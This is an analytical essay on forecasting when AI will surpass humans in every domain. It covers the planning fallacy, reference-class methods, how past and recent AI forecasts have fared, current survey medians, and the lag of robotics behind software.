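A drug trial that researchers expect to take five years will probably take longer, because most projects run late. Some skeptics expected the same of AI, for what Rosenberg and colleagues call "planning fallacy-like reasons". If they are right, even a careful forecast based on adding up the remaining work will probably give too early a date for AI surpassing humans in every domain.

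### Why projects run late

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report they published as a paper in 1979. A forecaster can use facts about the project itself, such as a building's design and schedule, or the record of how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Tversky thought people relied mostly on facts about the project itself, even when they had a good record of similar ones.

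A forecast based on a plan tends to be too early because a plan describes what happens if nothing goes wrong. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten possible problems, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. People who know this often add some slack, but usually too little, because they start from the original figure and don't move far from it.

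To measure the planning fallacy, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994) asked 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in.

| What the students assumed | Average prediction | Share who finished by their predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as it could | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
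| Everything goes as badly as it could | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best estimate. This average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Students who expected to take longer than others generally did, so the estimates had some predictive value.

Reminding people when they had finished past work did not help much. In another experiment, students recalled that they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish the next one much earlier. The bias disappeared only when they also had to work out how their past experience might apply to the new assignment. Their predictions were still no more accurate, but they were as likely to be too late as too early.

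The researchers also compared students' predictions about a computer assignment with observers' predictions. The students expected to finish in 5.5 days but took 6.8. The observers, who knew each student's deadline and prediction, expected them to take 8.5 days. The observers avoided the planning fallacy but overestimated the time, and they were no more accurate overall.

### Forecasting from similar projects

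Large projects also overrun their budgets. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 20.4% for roads, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 44.7% for railways. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years, so planners either had not learned from earlier overruns or had reasons not to.

His remedy is reference-class forecasting. A forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, called a reference class, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The forecaster does not need to guess what will go wrong, because the past results already reflect whatever went wrong before. Governments in Britain, Denmark, Hong Kong and elsewhere have used the method for very large projects, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016).

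Kahneman learned from his own mistake to base forecasts on how similar projects had gone. He was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert had made an optimistic forecast too, without thinking of these teams. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

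Some bad forecasts are deliberate. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes an engineer who explains that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation and expects it to matter most where the most money is at stake. AI companies need tens of billions of dollars for data centres, which gives their leaders a reason to promise results soon. That incentive is a good reason to discount a company's promises, but a weaker reason to discount forecasts by people who aren't raising money.

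### From student theses to AI

None of the skeptics set out the argument in full, though Ash wrote that technology takes "time and iteration". Spelled out, the argument might run:

1. People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take.
2. Forecasts of all-domain AI within a few decades are forecasts of this kind.
3. The forecasters have not already allowed for the bias.
4. So all-domain AI will probably arrive later than they expect.

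Strong evidence shows that people underestimate how long their own projects will take. But the concerned group were mostly people who study AI and its risks, and most timeline forecasters are also observers, so adding 60% to their forecasts may correct for a bias they don't have. Observers may still adopt the bias if they rely on dates from the people building AI. Some forecasters have also already allowed for the planning fallacy. Todd, for example, counted it among his reasons to expect unforeseen obstacles.

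AI also differs from a thesis because many teams are working on it, and AI will first reach a given level when any one of them succeeds. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of finishing on schedule, about the same as the students. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finishes on time is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If they all need the same missing breakthrough, they will probably all be late together, and the chance stays close to 30%. Real companies are between these two cases, since they face many of the same obstacles but try different solutions and copy what works.

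Growing resources can make up for some of the underestimate. Suppose research speed doubles every two years, and a forecaster who has allowed for this expects the work to take five years. If the work turns out to be 60% larger, it will take 6.2 years rather than eight, because the extra work is done when research is fastest. But the forecast then depends on growth continuing. If research speed stops rising after two years, even the original amount of work takes more than seven years, and the larger amount takes more than 11. Anyone who expects AI soon because investment is rising has at least as much reason to worry about a slowdown in investment as about unforeseen work.

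Finally, nobody has an agreed list of what all-domain AI must do, whereas a student knows what a finished thesis looks like. Even if everyone keeps to schedule, forecasters can get the date wrong because they misjudged what the goal involves, as happened early in the field's history.

### What the pioneers promised

In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Some early researchers had also expected that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could do almost nothing else. A more accurate timeline would not have corrected the mistaken belief that a machine that mastered chess would be close to general intelligence.

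The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. By 1970, he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in around 1994. His predicted date had become about 15 years later over those 11 years, though the two predictions describe slightly different machines.

Other famous predictions are less damning in context. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of the originals for Open Philanthropy, looked at Simon's 1960 claim that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as handling rough terrain and serving customers face to face. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky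 denied saying it, and the article contained so many errors that his denial may well be true.

Less famous researchers were more cautious. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a survey about when computers would show adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, as Grace points out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015). That was too early, but perhaps not by much. If such a system arrives in 2030, the wait will have been 58 years, 16% longer than the median forecast. The survey seems to have offered only a few answers to choose from, so its median is rough.

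The survey suggests that famous predictions make a poor reference class. Optimists had more reason than others to publish a date, and newspapers had more reason to print theirs. A person who thought human-level AI was 60 years away might never have said so in public.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s, and reduced each to a single date. About a third put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That range is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem relevant, with little risk of an embarrassing failure before they retire. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest.

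The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The authors had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a prediction, including whether it rested on expert authority. As a result, some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and said that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

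Armstrong then sorted the predictions again.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic, as the planning fallacy would lead us to expect. But people who think AGI is near are also more likely to work on it, so the work may not have caused the optimism. Each group is also small, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from three sets of people, one of them a close-knit circle of futurists who had met in the 1990s.

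The cluster of forecasts at 10 to 25 years mostly remains after the correction, except among people outside AI and futurism. But forecasters did not say "20 years" every year. AI Impacts, whose *Michie Survey* page covers the 1972 survey, also lists later ones, including a 2005 survey with a median date of 2085. Most forecasts since 2022 have underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy.

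### What AI development resembles

Reference-class forecasting works only if the forecaster picks a suitable class. Kahneman and Tversky advised moving one's own estimate towards the average for the class, and moving it further when such estimates have been less reliable in the past:

corrected estimate = class average + reliability × (own estimate − class average)

Suppose a forecaster estimates 10 years, and the estimate's reliability is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If similar technologies took 12 years on average, the corrected estimate is 11.5 years. If they took 40, it is 32.5. When a forecaster's estimate is unreliable, the corrected estimate depends mostly on which technologies are counted as similar.

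Large software projects are an obvious comparison for AI development, since an AI model is software. They often run over budget and finish late. But a bank that orders a new payment system needs all of it to work, whereas an AI company can release whatever it has and keep improving it.

The skeptics' most discouraging comparison is with fusion power. Physicists have expected practical fusion within a few decades since the 1950s, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet. But AI that can do only part of a job already brings in billions of dollars, which pay for the next model, whereas a reactor that almost works earns nothing. The comparison would fit AI better if progress depended on a single breakthrough and investors lost patience.

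Self-driving cars may be the best guide to when AI will surpass humans in the last few domains, because companies promised them years too early and rare, difficult cases held them back.

Computer chips are the most encouraging comparison. Individual chip factories often open late, but for decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of progress "grind", meaning steady work by many people whose delays and successes average out. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well, but not insight. For example, they thought nobody could date a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though they guessed it was probably not close. An insight that is hard to date won't necessarily come later than forecast.

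Recent gains in AI's abilities seem to come more from steady, incremental work than from insight, so computer chips are probably the better comparison for powerful AI. The skeptics' comparisons are stronger for the last domains, which may require insight or contain many rare cases.

Wesley, one of the concerned, thought we could learn less from reference classes about AI than about most things, and preferred to argue from how AI works. Kahneman and Tversky partly agreed. They thought that some questions, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, were essentially unique, and that experts had to answer them from the details of the case. But they also suggested that projects with little else in common can still be compared by how far they overran, as a percentage of the original estimate. A skeptic can therefore accept that AI is unlike anything before it and still expect the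 people who build it to take longer than they estimate.

### How much delay an overrun can explain

A team that expects to finish in five years but overruns by 60%, about as much as the students did, will take 5 × 1.6 = 8 years. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, which was 22 years away when they gave it. The same overrun could stretch those 22 years to about 35 and move the date to about 2058.

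| Size of overrun | Five years becomes | 2045 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 2045 |
| 60% | 8 years | 2058 |
| Sydney Opera House: 16 years instead of about 6 | 13 years | 2082 |
| Kahneman's curriculum: 8 years instead of about 2 | 20 years | 2111 |
| The overrun needed to reach 2450 | 97 years | 2450 |

The concerned expected displacement by 2045, and the wait would have to be 19 times as long as they expected to reach the skeptics' date of 2450. An overrun proportionally as large as that of the Sydney Opera House, a notorious planning disaster, would still put displacement in this century.

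Splitting the work into stages doesn't change this. If AI has to pass through ten stages and each takes 60% longer than planned, the whole process also takes 60% longer.

A skeptic could answer that averages and famous cases understate how late projects can run. Flyvbjerg reports that project results can follow a power law, in which extreme overruns are much more common than under a bell curve. If half of all projects in a very bad class took more than twice as long as planned, a quarter more than four times as long and an eighth more than eight times as long, about 5% would take more than 19 times as long. That would justify a small chance of waiting until 2450, but the median project would take only twice as long, which would move the date from 2045 to 2067.

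Abandoned projects are a better argument for a very late date. The curriculum expert remembered that 40% of similar teams had never finished, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never" when asked when AI would displace humans. But when a curriculum team gives up, there is usually nobody left to finish the work, whereas an AI company's rivals can hire its staff and carry on. AI would go unfinished only if nearly everyone stopped, because of a ban, a lasting loss of investment or an obstacle that nobody could get past. The planning fallacy is a good reason to add years, or perhaps a few decades, to an optimistic forecast. A skeptic who expects to wait for centuries has to argue that nearly everyone will stop, or that people will stay in charge long after AI surpasses them.

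## How forecasts have fared and what they say now

Since 2022, AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected on most of the questions that anyone has scored. If forecasters suffered from the planning fallacy, progress should have been slower than they expected. The record is still short, though, and mostly covers test scores and revenue.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, including four on how well AI would do on tests of ability. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the chance each group had given to what happened.

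| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

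Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Language models improved faster than people expected, and this probably explains all four results. Odds of 65 to 1 may therefore overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better. Together, the four results may be worth little more than a single one, which favours the experts by between two to one and four to one.

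The experts may also just have been more optimistic about technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were right only about AI.

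Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. The institute notes that such rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, anyone who predicts that a steady trend in AI will soon speed up or slow down needs a good reason.

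Forecasters who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly, so we can't use the scores to decide whether to trust the skeptics or the concerned on the risk of catastrophe.

### Forecasts made since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of newer forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders expected it slightly too early, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

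| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
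| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters on both tests, but his forecasts were still much too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can climb. If the best score on a test rises from 5% to 10% in a year, adding five points a year gives 25% after three more years, but doubling every year gives 80%.

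Some progress was slower than forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software, respondents to a 2025 survey expected a score of 88% by the end of the year. The best model reached 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Todd's forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too optimistic.

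Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So far, the skeptics' view that the world absorbs AI slowly has held up much better than forecasts of slow progress in AI itself.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous one by the end of 2027, because he thought new insights might be much harder for it than difficult problems with known answers. On this question, the skeptics in the 2023 study had been less cautious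 than the concerned.

In the same survey, the researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2042. They apparently thought AI would take longer to solve a famous open problem than to learn everything people do for a living, but it solved problems of that kind first. A forecast date for all-domain AI depends heavily on which tasks the forecaster thinks will be hardest, and this evidence suggests that AI researchers are not very good at judging that.

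### From test scores to every domain

Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath about five years after he made the forecast, but it reached 94% in just over a year. Whether forecasts of when AI will surpass humans in every domain are also about four times too slow depends on how much of the remaining work resembles the tests.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects all-domain AI in 2050. They allow eight years for AI to master work that resembles today's tests and another 16 for everything else. If AI masters the test-like work four times as fast as they expect, that part takes two years and the date moves to 2044. If AI masters both parts four times as fast, the date moves to 2032.

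Nearly all the scored questions are about work that is easy to test, so they provide little evidence about the other 16 years. But they make a late date harder to defend if it assumes slow progress in mathematics or programming.

More recent forecasts of time horizons may be less wrong than they first looked. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters. AI's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. But the best figure was still about three hours in September, so the forecast might turn out to be quite close.

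The experts also expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from three hours to eight is about 1.4 doublings, which would take four to nine months at METR's trend rates since 2019.

### AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes unusually many checkable predictions. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year.

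The forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this to happen (their mode). Many people took it to be the date by which the forecasters thought it would probably happen, but their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050.

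Kokotajlo already had a good record. In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander reviews it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. Alexander thought nearly everything else was right, though he had some reason to be generous because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

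In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, and AI was speeding up software research less than predicted. Counting each prediction equally gives an average of 75%, but the forecasters thought this was a worse measure and used the lower figure.

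By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. The scenario's rapid advance runs from 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 90%, from March 2027 to the spring of 2028. These estimates assume the pace stays constant.

The scenario has been much more accurate than most forecasts, although it predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. But its boldest claims are about 2027, so grading its first year doesn't test them. Naam also objects that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of the tasks AI can manage in real research.

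### Honest updating or an unreliable method

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. By January 2026, they expected AI to automate coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Kokotajlo explained that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Others had also moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

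Then the dates moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the January and April figures for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, both forecasters said that even the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

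Good forecasters can change their forecasts, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change, because a forecaster who already expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. Moving to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026 is consistent with this. AI Impacts' surveys look worse. Each survey asked a new group, but the median date for AI that can do every task has moved earlier every time, from 2061 to about 2060, then 2047, then 2042.

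There is also a limit to how much a good forecaster's probability should move in total. If it starts at p, the squares of all the later changes should add up, on average, to

p × (1 − p)

by the time everyone knows the answer. Kokotajlo's 27% gives a total of about 0.20. In November, his group gave AI that matches top experts a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. He is the most bullish of them, so suppose his own figure is now 65%. The change from 27% is 0.38, and its square is 0.14. He would have used up nearly three quarters of the movement we should expect over the whole life of the forecast. That is reasonable if the news was important enough. If he dropped back to 27% next year, the total would reach 0.29, and it would look as though he was overreacting to each new report.

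The method also leaves a lot to judgement. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four, mostly because of new data. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of one hour, and assuming steady doubling and 2,000 working hours in a year, the wait is 69 months with the old numbers and 44 with the new ones. Lowering the requirement, if done first, accounts for about nine months of the difference. His full model gives earlier dates because it assumes that the trend will speed up, but it is just as open to this kind of judgement.

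Others think the forecasters changed their minds too late. Zvi argues that they should have believed Anthropic and OpenAI about the companies' pace months before METR confirmed it. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) worried instead that Anthropic had removed too much of the evidence for such a large change to be justified.

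The forecasters seem to be updating honestly with a method that has a large margin of error. They publish their reasons and their old dates, and they have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. But their own model did not predict the acceleration that changed their minds. They also belong to a small community whose members influence one another, so agreement among several of them on 2027 is weaker evidence than it would be among forecasters who didn't know one another.

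### Current forecasts

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) gives the most recent figure from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events.

| Who, and when | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
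| The same survey | Every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, including all white-collar work | None given; 35% to 65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
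| Metaculus, early 2026 | "Strong AGI", which includes having a robot assemble a model car | November 2033 |

LEAP's dates are earlier than they would be if they counted the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100, and assumed that it would when naming a year. To find the date by which AGI is as likely as not, we need the year in which

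0.8 × (chance by that year, if it happens before 2100) = 0.5

The chance in brackets must therefore be 62.5%. The experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, so a 62.5% chance falls about halfway between those years, around 2057. This date is approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median year.

LEAP's definition of AGI is fairly close to that of powerful AI in the 2023 study, which gave no median year for it. LEAP's superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than its experts do, although in the 2022 tournament superforecasters were much slower than experts to foresee AI's progress. LEAP's superforecasters are not the same people as the 2023 skeptics, most of whom were also superforecasters. But someone who shared the LEAP superforecasters' view of when AGI will arrive and still expected AI to displace humans in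 2450 would have to expect about 400 years between the two events.

### Two answers from the same researchers

AI Impacts' survey gives 2042 as the date when AI will be able to do every task and 2098 as the date for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, but the date for occupations is 56 years later.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the difference was even larger in the 2023 survey, at more than 69 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the forecast date for every occupation was already 48 years earlier than it had been a year before. The researchers who run the survey don't know why the answers differ so much. People asked about tasks may think of typical ones, while those asked about occupations may think of the hardest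 job they can imagine and every possible obstacle.

AI Impacts tried to rule some of this out by telling people who answered the question about tasks to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury. The question about tasks is probably the closest any large survey has to a question about all-domain AI, because it includes physical work. But changing one word moved the researchers' answers by half a century, which should not have happened if they had firm views about when AI will be able to do everything.

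AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the two questions and reporting a range instead of a single year. On the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

The sample also has problems. Only about 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 people after the organisers removed anyone they had invited by mistake. Researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field. On the other hand, the survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journal used to find participants. The answers also predate nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

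### Costs, physical work and slowdowns

A cost limit can delay a milestone even after AI is able to do the work. Suppose AI can do a job for 20 times what a person charges, and its cost halves every year. It will meet LEAP's limit of five times the human cost in two years, but it will take more than four years to become cheaper than a person, as AI Impacts requires. If its cost instead falls tenfold every year, it will meet LEAP's limit in about seven months and AI Impacts' in about 16.

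LEAP's experts gave a later date than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, even though only AI Impacts' question included physical work, which should make the date later. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale, which excludes a model that a company keeps to itself, and that more than half of its panel agree that AGI exists. These requirements might add a few years. The rest of the difference probably comes from asking different people and combining their answers differently.

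Some researchers think AGI already exists, at least under a loose definition. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such AI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the question did not require AI to beat the best people or master every occupation.

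Some forecasts depend on conditions about slowdowns that are easy to overlook. AI Impacts asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could. Suppose the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is 50% if nobody slows down, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

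### What a LEAP question really asked

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the experts had been asked to estimate what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why the difference matters.

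An expert might be certain that AI will progress moderately but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. This expert should answer 23%, despite seeing no chance of rapid progress. Another expert might see a 60% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 40% chance that nobody does. This expert could reasonably answer 60% or 100%, depending on whether they give an average or the most likely result. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings still stood. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking directly for the chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

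## Physical skills and the tasks left to humans

LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to unload a van. Rosenberg and colleagues reviewed the skeptics' written answers and held three follow-up calls to find out why they expected such a long wait after powerful AI. The skeptics said that robots would lag behind software, and that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people even after AI could do more than 95% of mental work.

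### Moravec's paradox

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, partly because three of them had driven into a construction zone, which almost any human driver can avoid.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in the 1980s and gave an evolutionary explanation for it. Animals have had to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. Human brains therefore do these things very well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard because people aren't very good at it. A machine can therefore surpass them without being very good at it either.

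The superforecaster Dan Mayland used the paradox to check his forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he tried not to assume that problems people find extremely hard would also be hard for AI. He gave AI a 40% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, about twice the median forecast of LEAP's experts. That now looks wise, although the question also requires the prize's organisers to accept the proof, which takes at least two years.

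Evolution can't be the whole explanation, though. AI could recognise objects in photographs and transcribe speech years before it could do research mathematics, even though animals were seeing and hearing long before people did algebra. Developers had millions of labelled photographs and hours of transcribed speech to train on, but nobody has a comparable record of the forces a hand applies when it ties a shoelace. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also predicts that the speed of progress will depend partly on the supply of good training data.

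If missing data is the main obstacle, robots could catch up quickly once someone finds a cheap source of it, such as videos of people working. Simulation is another possible source. Mitchell (2026), in *Forrester predicts cautious surge in humanoid robots*, reports that the research firm Forrester credits artificially generated movements with helping to cut the development of one Nvidia robot model from three months to 36 hours. But a simulated cable or wet floor doesn't behave quite like a real one, so developers still have to test the robot in an actual building. Even AI that could do all the thinking in robotics research would have to wait for those tests.

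### Where robots stand in 2026

Factories already use millions of robots. The consultancy Deloitte expected the number installed worldwide to reach about 5.5 million by 2026. Most repeat a few movements in a space that engineers have arranged around them. Yearly sales have stayed at about 500,000 since 2021, so the rapid progress in AI since then has not yet led factories to buy more robots.

Investors are more excited about humanoid robots, which could in principle use the tools and buildings that people use. Bank of America estimates that funding for them grew from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025, and that more than 50 companies were building them by January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Tesla uses its humanoid, Optimus, in its own factories. Elon Musk hoped to sell it to the public by the end of 2027, but warned that the rollout would be "agonizingly slow".

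In 2023, Ash, one of the skeptics, was sure that robots able to do human-level tasks would not be widely available by 2030. Ash reasoned that for that to happen, a consumer market for them would already have had to start. Companies have launched about 150 humanoid products since the market began to form, but most are far from doing what a person can, so Ash may well be right.

Humanoid robots now do mostly repetitive jobs in orderly places. According to Mitchell, BMW uses them for assembly work that is hard on people's bodies, and a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot reportedly handled 30% of the material transport in a warehouse without an error. Such figures tend to come from companies that make or have bought the robots. They are better evidence of where firms are trying humanoids than of how well the robots would work elsewhere.

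Forecasters expect robot prices to fall before the technical problems are solved. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* shows a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 by then. But learning a task from video is easier than doing it reliably in an unfamiliar kitchen. A professional forecaster in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* says humanoid robots are still experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and don't yet see or handle things well enough.

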